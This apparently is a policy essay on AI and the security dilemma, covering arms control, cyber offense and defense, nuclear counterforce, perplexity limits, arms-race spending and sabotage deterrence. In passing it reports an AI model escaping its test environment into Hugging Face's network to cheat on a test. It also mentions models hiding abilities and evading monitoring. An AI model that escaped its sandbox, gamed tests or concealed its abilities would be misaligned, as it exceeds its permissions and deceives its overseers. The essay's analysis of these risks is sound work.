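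A small model on a drone would keep working after the data center that trained it was gone, at least until the enemy changed its camouflage. A system like Maven depends on large models that need many chips and on connections to many intelligence sources. It worked quickly against Iran, but an opponent able to cut those connections during a war could leave its users with the same weapons and much worse software, relying on whatever planning their staff could still do by hand.

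## Does software make the dilemma more severe?

The wars in Ukraine and Iran show what software does for armies that are already fighting, but the security dilemma starts in peacetime, when a government sees a rival acquire something and has to guess what it is for and how much harm it could do. In Jervis's theory, the guess is most dangerous when outsiders can't tell offensive capabilities from defensive ones and attacking is easier than defending. Models and data clearly make it harder to tell offensive and defensive capabilities apart. Their effect on the balance between attack and defense varies more. In cyberspace, AI seems to help attackers now and may help defenders later. It could also help an attacker find hidden nuclear weapons.

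### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Jervis wrote mostly about telling offensive arms from defensive ones. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) ask when states can use treaties to limit technologies that have both military and civilian uses. They think it depends on two features of the technology.

One is distinguishability, which for them means how easily military uses can be told apart from civilian ones. They judge it by whether the military version differs in appearance, development or deployment, and by how long it takes to convert one version into the other. When the two are hard to tell apart, a treaty needs closer monitoring.

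The other feature is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. Wide use makes monitoring riskier, because inspectors may learn about things the treaty doesn't cover. While an inspector at a nuclear fuel plant learns little about a country's tanks, one who visits a civilian drone factory to check that it makes no armed drones may learn enough to help sabotage the country's drone production.

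| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell military from civilian** | Missile silos since about 1970: the best prospects for a treaty | Warships: treaties that each side checks mainly with its own intelligence |
| **Hard to tell military from civilian** | Nuclear fuel plants, biotechnology before 1953: treaties with intrusive inspections or a narrow scope | Biotechnology since 1953, satellites since 1970, cyber weapons: a "dead zone" where treaties fail |

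Missile silos show how a technology can become easier to control. In 1964 the superpowers discussed freezing the number of ballistic missiles each had. At the time, Soviet space rockets and nuclear missiles used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans demanded inspections of both. The Soviets refused, and the talks failed. By the early 1970s, space rockets were larger than missiles and still flew from a few well-known sites, while missiles sat in underground silos. The Americans stopped demanding inspections, and the SALT agreements limited long-range missiles. Spy satellites had also improved, but Vaynman and Volpe argue that the change in the rockets mattered independently.

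Biotechnology changed in the opposite direction. Before the revolution in molecular biology, which Vaynman and Volpe date from 1953, weapons research was hard to tell from peaceful research, but biotechnology had few uses. States agreed in 1925 to ban the use of biological weapons in war, the activity outsiders can most easily see. Biotechnology then spread through medicine and industry. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the weapons themselves but has no verification system, and the Soviet Union ran a large secret program after signing it.

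Vaynman and Volpe sorted 24 weapons technologies into 29 cases, since some technologies changed position over time. By their own grading, 23 cases strongly support the theory, one supports it moderately, and five are neutral. But the dead zone contains only five cases, and one is motor vehicles, which governments presumably had little wish to ban.

A training cluster (the thousands of linked chips on which developers build a model) is easy to find, but it is hard to tell what it is used for. Clusters for chatbots and for war planning can use the same chips in the same kind of building, and the owner can switch from one use to the other by starting a different job. Banks, hospitals and an air force may all use the same cluster. Training clusters therefore belong in the dead zone, unless a treaty limits all large clusters regardless of purpose. Enforcing such a treaty wouldn't require telling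 military from civilian computing, but the limits would restrict the civilian uses that governments most want to keep.

This placement extends the theory beyond its evidence, because Vaynman and Volpe left components and means of production out of their data. They note that most of these would be indistinguishable and widely used, and that no international agreement limits them. But they also note that states had little to gain from limiting them, which may not be true of AI chips.

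A file of model weights is even harder to control. Photographs can't reveal what it is, and a general model can help a nurse or a missile planner depending on the instructions it is given. Narrow models are a partial exception. One trained on the Zhousidun dataset's pictures of destroyers has few civilian uses, but an inspector would have to open the file and test it to find that out.

Vaynman and Volpe expect attempts to control military AI to fail, even after governments better understand what it can do. Inspectors would need access to the inner workings of AI systems, and states would refuse for fear of exposing other forces and commercial products. They suggest limiting what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but a violation would then become visible only after it had done damage.

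### Looking inside a rival's systems

AI can also blur Jervis's original distinction between offense and defense, as spacecraft did in the Cold War. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite can repair it or sabotage it. In talks on anti-satellite weapons, the Soviets therefore wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans worried about weapons hidden on Soviet satellites. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the information disclosed by inspections could create "an unacceptable risk." Three rounds of talks failed between 1978 and 1989. A model that finds software flaws is just as ambiguous, because its owner can fix the flaws or exploit them.

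Ben Buchanan described a related problem in *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* (2017). A serious cyberattack can take months to prepare, because the attacker has to get into a network, learn its layout and keep a way back in. A government that wants to be able to attack in a crisis therefore has to break in well beforehand. But a government that only wants to defend itself also has a reason to break in, because seeing its rivals' tools and targets in advance helps it stop their attacks. One of Buchanan's examples is the NSA's penetration of a Chinese hacking operation known as Byzantine Candor. Both kinds of intrusion look much the same to whoever discovers them, and the cautious assumption is that an attack is coming.

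Much of this also applies to models. Suppose Chinese intelligence officers break into an American laboratory to find out whether its unreleased model could disable Chinese air defenses. Their motive is defensive, but the access they need to test the model may also let them copy it, delete it or corrupt its training data. The laboratory can't tell whether they came to test the model or to steal or sabotage it.

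Copying makes the problem worse than in Buchanan's original cases, because inspecting a rival's model and acquiring it can be the same act.

Open-weight models avoid this problem, since nobody has to break in to examine them. American testers, for example, could assess Z.AI's GLM-5.3 without entering a Chinese network. Governments can also test commercial models through ordinary accounts, although the companies selling them may have trouble telling a foreign government's tests from an attempt at distillation.

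The dilemma is therefore most severe for models that companies keep private, and companies have reason to guard those more closely. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. Better security makes theft less likely, but it also means foreign governments know less about what the model can do.

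### When both sides search for flaws

Researchers disagreed about whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in cyberspace long before AI could find flaws by itself. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, collected nine arguments for each side. He expects AI to have some of its largest and earliest effects in cyberspace because both the training and the fighting take place on computers.

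Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe offer a way to reconcile some of the disagreement in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019). In their models of ground invasions and of attacks on software, extra effort by both sides helps the attacker while effort is low and helps the defender once it is high. A small invading force can exploit gaps in a thinly held border, but a defender with enough troops can close them.

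Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and an attacker and a defender search for them independently with equal skill. The attacker can use any flaw it has found that the defender has not fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | Usable flaws if the defender fixes half of what it finds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 9 | 10 |
| 50 percent | 25 | 38 |
| 90 percent | 9 | 50 |
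| 99 percent | 1 | 50 |

Better searching for software flaws eventually favors the defender only if repairs keep up. As searching improves, the danger rises and then almost disappears if the defender fixes every flaw it finds, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument implies. If the defender can fix only half of them, better searching never comes to favor the defense.

In 2026, software flaws found by AI often went unrepaired. Anthropic keeps a public ledger of these flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) describes a critical review by the security firm VulnCheck, which counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, a repair rate of about 4 percent. The final rate should be higher, because some of the reports were presumably recent and some fixes may not have reached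 the ledger. But even a finished repair protects only the users who install it, and it shows attackers where the flaw was, which is how GLM-5.3 could attack Firefox.

Attackers have not used most of the new flaws. According to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026), the number recorded that year had passed 100,000 by mid-November, while the share that attackers exploit had stayed near 1.4 percent. At that rate, doubling the total also about doubles the number of exploited flaws, from fewer than 700 to roughly 1,400.

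Cost may also favor the attacker. *Tipping the Scales* (CNAS, 2025) points out that the most powerful AI takes a lot of computing power to run. If a thorough search of one program costs $1,000 and an organization relies on 5,000 programs, checking them all costs $5 million, while an attacker can spend $1,000 on the one that looks weakest. Chips therefore have defensive value, which discussions of chip controls tend to leave out.

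Attackers have also been short of skilled people. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, argues that this shortage is the main reason cyberattacks have not had strategic effects, and that AI will ease it. If so, the number of serious attacks could rise even if each one became less likely to succeed.

Defenders also have AI. Irregular Warfare Initiative's *AI in Cyber Conflict* describes how an AI model broke out of its test environment and into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on a test. AI agents helped the company catch the intrusion almost at once. The article predicts that AI will favor attackers in the short term and defenders in the long term. That forecast seems reasonable, but a long-term advantage does little to reassure a government that has thousands of unrepaired flaws and a rival that can search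 for them now.

### Cheap aircraft and better hiding

The RAND report *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare* (Burdette, 2026) divides war into four competitions: quantity versus quality, hiding versus finding, centralized versus decentralized command, and cyber offense versus cyber defense. ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes the findings of Zachary Burdette and his six co-authors in detail.

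They think AI could help defenders in cyberspace most by writing better code, so that programs go on sale with fewer flaws. If the program in the example had started with 10 flaws, the attacker's best case would fall from 25 usable flaws to two or three. But the AI systems that guard a network can also become targets, and an attacker who takes one over may get access to everything it protects.

To compare quantity with quality, they use the Lanchester square law, a formula from the First World War. It measures a force's strength as the quality of each weapon times the square of the number of weapons. The number is squared because a larger force has more shooters and also gives the enemy more targets. Suppose 300 advanced fighters, each nine times as effective as a cheap drone, meet 950 such drones. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500. The drones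 win, and about 300 of them survive.

Burdette and colleagues estimate that China's J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter would, so 950 robotic fighters would cost about as much as 200 J-20s. The square law is a crude guide to air combat because it assumes that every aircraft can find and shoot at the enemy throughout the battle. But if it is even roughly right, AI makes weapons hardware more important, because once software replaces the pilot, the side that can build more aircraft has the advantage. Huntington thought arms races in quantity were more likely to end in war than races in quality.

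Both attackers and defenders can buy cheap drones, so it is unclear which side gains more. Outsiders may find the drones hard to count because owners can store them for years, like missiles, with occasional tests and no training flights for pilots.

Burdette and colleagues are skeptical that AI will make the battlefield transparent. They describe "fog of war machines," software that directs decoys, sends fake radio traffic and moves troops when no satellite is overhead. They also argue that combining reports from many sensors is an NP-hard problem, which means no known method is always fast. But this shows only that some cases are hard, and approximate methods often give good answers to the cases an army meets. They argue more convincingly that AI, however intelligent, can't analyze information that the sensors never collected. They therefore expect armies to keep mixing central and local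 command, since headquarters and front-line units each know things the other doesn't.

### Finding hidden nuclear weapons

Hiding matters most for nuclear forces. In *The New Era of Counterforce* (2017), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that counterforce, or destroying an enemy's nuclear weapons before it can use them, is becoming easier. States have protected these weapons largely by hardening them, as in silos, or hiding them, as on submarines and mobile launchers. More accurate missiles have made hardening less effective, and better sensors and computing have done the same to hiding.

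The speed of analysis matters because launchers move. Suppose a satellite photographs a mobile launcher that can drive at 50 kilometers per hour. If analysts need an hour to detect it in the photograph, the launcher could be anywhere within 50 kilometers, an area of about 7,900 square kilometers. If a model detects it in six minutes, the area shrinks to about 79 square kilometers. Analyzing the photograph ten times faster makes the search area a hundred times smaller, without any change to the satellite or the missile. The reduction is smaller if the launcher has to stay on roads.

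Weisiger thinks hiding will stay easier than finding, and the use of decoys supports his view. If 100 real launchers travel among 900 fakes, an attacker has to hit 1,000 targets. But if a model recognizes nine out of ten fakes, only 190 targets remain. Neither side can be sure beforehand how well the model or the decoys will work, and an attacker that is wrong about even a few launchers could lose its cities to retaliation.

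A nuclear power would fear such a model because of the missiles that would then be fired at its launchers. Removing either the model or the missiles might make the launchers safe again, so the model joins weapons hardware at the core of the dilemma without replacing it.

Models that analyze satellite images make the dilemma harder to manage because a state can't observe improvements in its rival's models the way it can count new silos. The same satellites and models also monitor crops and watch for attacks. A cautious government may therefore build more warheads, or prepare to launch them sooner, in response to an ability its rival doesn't have.

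### Inspectors and spies

Inspections could settle some of these doubts, but monitoring can also serve espionage, as Daley (2026) shows in *Proving the Negative* using the history of nuclear testing. In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site. Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. More inspections would have given more assurance but also more opportunities to spy.

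Suppose 100 unexplained tremors occur in a year and ten of them are secret tests. Three inspections of randomly chosen sites would have a 27 percent chance of catching at least one test. Seven inspections, the American number, would have a 53 percent chance, which would still give a cheater nearly even odds of escaping detection. That August, the two countries and Britain instead banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they could monitor from a distance, but still allowed underground tests.

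Inspections can work when inspectors have to see very little. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years (AMC Insights, Uppsala University, 2026). They checked every truck that left for banned missiles, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Watching the gate was enough because a missile is too big to leave any other way. Inspectors at a gate could miss a file of model weights, which can fit on a memory card or leave through a cable.

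Inspectors could more plausibly monitor the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have governments locate existing AI chips and place them under monitoring. Monitors could estimate how much training a site had done without seeing what its chips computed. IFP wants the United States to build a fully verifiable data center to test such methods, and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor compute without the other side's cooperation. Even limited monitoring would let a rival learn how many chips there are and where, which would help it attack them in a war.

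A later article in AMC Insights (2026) argues that governments could adopt reporting rules from arms control more easily than requirements for deep access to AI systems and training data. The think tank NIPP (2026) objects to applying the arms control analogy to AI at all. In its view, AI is a general-purpose capability, so countries compete over inputs such as compute, chip factories and talent, and a treaty that counts and caps weapons doesn't fit. That is a good argument against counting models, but inspectors can count some of the inputs.

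*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, also argues that traditional arms control is poorly suited to AGI. It proposes new arrangements, such as an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian applications. By Vaynman and Volpe's reasoning, outsiders would find that separation the hardest to check.

### Limiting how well a model predicts text

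Compute limits also loosen as algorithms improve. If algorithms become 2.5 times as efficient each year, after three years a developer under the same limit can do what once took almost 16 times as much compute. In November 2026 OpenAI proposed basing limits partly on the trained model. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) suggested that companies adopt common limits on perplexity and other measurements, and stay within each one until they can understand and monitor AI well enough.

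Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. If a model always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4, and if it always gives one in eight, its perplexity is 8. Developers often use the logarithm of this number, which they call pretraining loss. They measure it after a model's initial training on text (pretraining) and before reinforcement learning, the stage in which the model practices tasks and receives rewards for doing them well.

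Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes someone at the evaluation group METR who thinks perplexity is a much better basis for pacing AI than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently. A perplexity limit would cover that kind of progress.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, welcomed the idea in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) but saw three problems with it. He also published his own company's figures. His first objection is that perplexity doesn't measure what a model learns after its initial training. According to 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general measure of ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3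 but scored lower, at 137 against 149. A falling limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, adds that o3's loss was about the same as GPT-4o's and much of the improvement between them came from reinforcement learning.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates the size of this gap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, ability still rose about half as fast as at the open-weight frontier. If closed models behave the same way, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a perplexity limit could at most halve the speed of progress.

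Kaplan also argues that a developer could easily worsen a model's perplexity without making the model weaker. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but any text with a Z in it would make its perplexity infinite. More subtly, a developer could train a model with a perplexity of 4 to give a probability of 10⁻³⁰ to the correct answer for 1 percent of the text. Its perplexity would rise to almost 8, although it would predict the other 99 percent as well as before.

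His remaining worry is that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that acts against its developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training environments contributed to some recent incidents. He would also track a finished model's overall ability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

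Larsen and colleagues support the proposal despite its faults. They think auditors could catch most cheating by reading the training code and data and by retraining the model to bring out abilities its developer had hidden. American companies might accept this if they all trusted the auditor. Between the United States and China, each side would have to show the other's experts the algorithms and data it most wants to protect. Pachocki admits that even publishing the scores shows competitors more clearly where OpenAI stands.

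| | Limit on training compute | Limit on perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| **What it misses** | Better algorithms and data | Gains after initial training |
| **How to cheat** | Hide chips or understate their use | Make the score worse on purpose |
| **What a rival can check from outside** | Large buildings, power supply, chip purchases | Almost nothing |
| **What an inspector needs to see** | Records of how the chips ran | Training code and data, and probably the model |

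A perplexity limit could also make cheating more tempting over time because, as Larsen and colleagues point out, developers would keep discovering better algorithms that the limit kept them from using fully. If algorithmic efficiency grew 2.5-fold a year, then after two years a company that broke the agreement, or a state that stole the algorithms, could start with methods about six times as efficient as those behind the last permitted model. Compliant rivals would have little warning. Jervis described this fear of being exploited, and Larsen and colleagues would reduce it by also limiting research on algorithms, which a foreign government would find even harder to verify.

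OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they did not propose a first limit, name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules. They were writing for companies. Governments that wanted to use the same measure to reassure each other would also have to decide whose inspectors could read whose training code.

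## Do states react to rivals' AI as they react to arms?

Britain responded to the German fleet by building more ships. If AI is now at the core of the security dilemma, governments should be reacting to their rivals' AI in the same way. Governments do guard AI more closely than they did a few years ago, and American officials often speak of a race with China. But military budgets don't show an AI arms race, and most of the new controls have commercial or domestic explanations as well as strategic ones. So far, states have reacted most clearly over chips. An attack on a rival's data centers would be the most dangerous reaction, but it is still hypothetical.

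### A test based on spending

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, argued that countries were competing in military AI but were not in an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition. In an arms race, two or more countries with roughly comparable capabilities and closely linked foreign policies raise their military spending abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not for domestic reasons. Wallace put normal growth in military spending at 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. In an arms race, it exceeds 10 percent and can reach 20 to 25 percent.

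Scharre thought the United States and China arguably met the conditions about capabilities and linked policies, but not the one about spending. Bloomberg Government had found $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, about 0.7 percent of the total.

That figure shows that AI spending was small, but not how fast it was growing. If the $5 billion had doubled three years in a row, to $40 billion, it would have raised a $700 billion budget by only 5 percent over the three years. Rivals could therefore race hard in military AI without producing the growth in total spending that Wallace looked for.

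More recent totals are mixed. The US Department of War's request for fiscal year 2027 is about $1.45 trillion, roughly 50 percent more than the $954 billion that SIPRI recorded for the United States in 2025. The two figures don't cover exactly the same spending, and Congress may not approve the request, but growth on that scale would be far above Wallace's threshold for an arms race. China's official defense budget rose by 7.2 percent in 2025, above his normal range but below that threshold.

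Little of the American increase is clearly for AI. The request's $74 billion for drones and defenses against them is about 5 percent of the total, and much of that must go to airframes, motors and interceptors. The $74 billion also excludes AI for planning and intelligence. China's published budget has no line for military AI, so outsiders can't apply the test to both countries.

Private spending has grown much faster. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) think it plausible that private spending on advanced AI now exceeds the military research budget of nearly every country. But Scharre had already pointed out that most private AI investment is not in weapons. The spending also fails Wallace's condition about causes, since companies build data centers mainly to serve paying customers.

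Hatz finds that scholars tend to agree with Scharre about AI competition as a whole, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military applications. Kempkey and colleagues go further, saying arms race dynamics are already visible in how countries test AI weapons in smaller wars and learn from one another.

### Losing control without overspending

Scharre thinks "security dilemma" describes the competition better than "arms race", because rivals can make each other less safe without spending much. If one navy lets software return fire within a second, a rival whose officers need a minute has a strong reason to automate too. Neither navy then has an advantage, and both have lost the minute in which an officer might have noticed a mistake. Trading programs have caused sudden market crashes in a similar way, but navies have no equivalent of the regulator who can halt trading for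 everyone.

Rivals may also rush weapons into service before testing them properly. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. To keep to its schedule, the program ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The program's manager blamed the rush on a funding deadline. Armed forces can therefore cut testing short even without a rival, and having one adds to the pressure.

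### What Washington and Beijing now guard

In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the US secretary of war, announced a strategy to "accelerate America's military AI dominance" and create an "AI-first" fighting force. The Kroc Institute at the University of Notre Dame, which quotes these phrases, says many national security elites believe that an AI arms race is under way and that the United States must win it. Hegseth said that military AI will be a race and so "speed wins," according to Lawfare, a website on law and national security. He also said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment," meaning that AI may not do quite what people intend.

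The Pentagon would have adopted AI even without a rival. It already had an AI strategy in 2018, and any organization of its size would want software that can read its documents. Rivalry better explains why Hegseth is willing to accept unreliable systems, because a country with no competitor could wait until they were reliable.

The government's treatment of commercial models is harder to interpret. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An executive order that month called for a voluntary framework giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed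 any licensing requirement, but the article describes the result as a licensing system in practice.

Export controls are meant to keep things from foreigners, so using one suggests the government had a rival in mind. But the models were available again after 19 days, whereas governments don't sell advanced weapons such as stealth aircraft to the general public. A government worried about criminals, or about the models themselves, would also have reason to want early access to new models. Outsiders can't easily tell which worry came first. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding the details in early November. Later that month it formally repealed the unenforced Biden-era export control on model weights.

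China proposed its own export controls on October 16, covering 23 AI technologies. Some involve models, computing clusters or agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would control the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It would exempt technology that developers have already made public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

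The draft seems better suited to protecting Chinese companies' unpublished engineering knowledge, which a government might want to do for commercial reasons alone, than to keeping Chinese models from an enemy. It leaves foreigners with fairly easy access to Chinese open-weight models, and Beijing would presumably restrict those downloads first if its main fear were that its models would strengthen an enemy. China's commerce ministry also said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. Still, the timing makes the draft look like a response to the United States, because in September Beijing had threatened countermeasures if Washington punished Chinese companies over distillation.

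The American chip controls are a clearer reaction to a rival. Washington aimed them at China for openly military reasons, and China has responded by trying to make its own chips and refusing some American ones. This resembles the cycle Herz described, though the contested asset is computing hardware and Washington has sometimes loosened the controls.

### Is the motive fear?

A state's reaction to a rival doesn't prove that the two are in a security dilemma, because states also compete for gain. In *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?*, Jervis (2001) described a real security dilemma as one in which both governments are preoccupied with defending themselves. They would regret the conflict and be open to ways of reducing it, but would worry that the other side would mistake a concession for weakness. Jervis looked for evidence of these motives in the archives, since fear and ambition can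 produce the same hostile acts and behavior alone would rarely reveal which was the cause.

Jervis found much fear on both sides, but concluded that the Cold War was at root a clash of social systems. Soviet leaders believed that history was moving toward communism and that they had a duty to help it along, so they never aimed to preserve the status quo. American leaders would gladly have preserved it, but they thought this was impossible and tried to reduce Soviet influence instead. He calls this a "deep" security dilemma, in which no available arrangement can make both sides feel safe, even if they would give up expansion in return for safety. Gavin responded by asking him, "If the Cold War is not a security dilemma, then what is?"

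Jervis made a partial exception for the arms competition after the mid-1960s, when each superpower could retaliate after any attack. Fear of inferiority then drove leaders on both sides more than hope of gain did. Mutual security became possible only when each side was willing to give up superiority if the other couldn't have it either.

The United States is not offering that bargain in AI. Two countries can't both have "dominance," just as they can't both have the larger army. Taiwan makes the problem worse because the two governments disagree about what the status quo is. American officials can see AI that helps defend the island as purely protective, while Beijing, which considers Taiwan part of China, can see it as a tool for keeping the country divided. If the rivalry is a security dilemma, it looks like a severe one. The archives that could settle whether it is one won't open for decades.

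Randall Schweller's objection that a greedy state poses a threat rather than a dilemma may also apply to AI. *Bandwagoning for Profit* (Schweller, 1994) argued that states often join the stronger side to share the spoils, as Italy did when it entered the Second World War in June 1940. If China or the United States wants AI to coerce other countries, its rivals are right to be afraid, and reassuring that state would only help it. This objection affects how rivals should respond more than which asset matters. Britain would have had to watch the German fleet closely whether Germany wanted safety or conquest.

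Prestige could be a motive too. Hatz describes a 2022 study by Barnhart, who found that prestige helped drive the US-Soviet space race and suggested it may also play a part in AI.

### Who benefits from talk of a race

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that China is racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They don't see the secrecy and technology controls that characterized the nuclear arms race. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors." The paper compares the lobbying, much of it by technology companies, to past cases in which groups with privileged information exaggerated foreign threats for their own benefit.

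The warnings are certainly convenient for the companies. Senator Ted Cruz, announcing a hearing in May 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden AI developers. But warnings that are profitable can also be true, and a better test is whether politicians still act on them when doing so costs companies money. The evidence is mixed. The decision to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China suited the company and is hard to reconcile with fear of a Chinese lead, but the November rule on rented chips restricts business that American companies would like to have.

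Rendall and colleagues' doubts apply to superintelligence, not to all military AI. China's armed forces have written about "intelligentized" war for years and now list it as a budget priority, so China could be arming with AI without trying to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues also warn that talk of a race could make China feel compelled to join one, so the talk could start a race where there was none.

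### When the weaker side has a reason to strike

A state that can't match a rival's AI could try to stop the rival from building it. Its targets would be data centers and perhaps chip factories. Even if it feared the rival's model, it would have to attack computing hardware.

Pruet and colleagues argue that the temptation to attack depends on how quickly AI's benefits arrive. They imagine two countries, one of which is permanently behind. If AI improves gradually as its developers add resources, the weaker country loses little by waiting and a great deal by starting a war. If a small lead suddenly becomes a decisive advantage, it could lose more by waiting than by attacking.

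Invented numbers illustrate how large the difference could be. Suppose a sudden advantage for its rival would be as bad for the weaker country as total defeat, a loss of 100, while a gradual advantage would be a loss of 10. An attack halves the chance that the rival's project succeeds. A missile strike loses the attacker 40 because of retaliation, and a covert cyberattack loses it 5. The table shows how likely the rival's project must be to succeed before an attack is worthwhile.

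| | Gradual advantage | Sudden advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Missile strike** | Never pays | Above 80 percent |
| **Covert cyberattack** | Never pays | Above 10 percent |

A country would therefore need to be nearly certain before bombing a data center, but it might act on suspicion alone if it expected sabotage to carry little risk. But if the rival identified the attacker and retaliated, the country could suffer as much for a cyberattack as for a missile strike.

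Pruet and colleagues also describe a middle case, "spiky" AI, which is extraordinarily capable in a few areas such as cybersecurity. A rival could then gain a sudden advantage in one kind of warfare while remaining ordinary in others. A sudden advantage in submarine detection, for instance, could threaten a nuclear deterrent. They calculate that if AI made undersea sensing advance ten times faster from 2030, the field would make a century of progress by 2040, before the last of the US Navy's planned Columbia-class submarines was first deployed.

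Steady improvement can also have sudden effects. In some military operations, an attractive first move turns out to be a mistake only several moves later. If such a trap closes on the sixth move, software will avoid it only if it looks at least six moves ahead. An army whose software improves from five moves to six can suddenly set traps that an opponent still at five can't see. This argument is only theoretical, and a real opponent might break off after the third move.

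Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would start a preventive war over AI. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and attacks may not eliminate a rival's program. The two leading AI powers both have nuclear weapons, and neither seems likely to start a war over activity that looks harmless. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and might do so again if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. A race would also add to tension over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

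### Sabotage as a deterrent

AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, think the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose a form of deterrence, Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), modeled on the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. A state would not try to dominate the world with superintelligence because it would expect its rivals to disable the project. The rivals could start with spying and covert cyberattacks and go as far as bombing data centers.

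Nuclear deterrence threatens punishment after an attack, when everyone can see that an attack has happened. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) requires rivals to act before a project succeeds, so they have to know how far along it is. They lose if they wait too long, but if they act too early, they attack a country that was doing nothing unusual.

Even good intelligence could lead to many mistaken attacks. Imagine that rivals watch 200 large AI projects, of which ten are real bids for dominance. Their spies recognize 90 percent of the real bids but raise false alarms about 10 percent of the ordinary projects. The spies would flag nine real bids and 19 ordinary projects, so if the rivals attacked every flagged project, about two-thirds of the attacks would hit the wrong target. Demanding stronger evidence would reduce the false alarms but let more real bids through.

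Intelligence on AI may well be worse than that. Pruet and colleagues note that important advances could happen inside a small data center and be almost impossible to see from outside. A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power its owner lets it use to reason, so even the owner may not know what it can do. Disabling a data center would not remove copies of the weights stored elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues cite critics including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, whose article is titled *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*.

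A state that only wants to deter its rivals may not need perfect intelligence, because a rival leader who thinks there is a fair chance of sabotage may hold back. But deterrence also requires rivals to believe that they will be left alone if they show restraint, and frequent false alarms would destroy that belief.

### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions used to justify an American crash program to build superintelligence are also reasons against one. Advocates of such a program assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this. The paper accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument. If they are true, China and Russia would see an American project as a threat to their survival and would have reason to attack it before it was finished.

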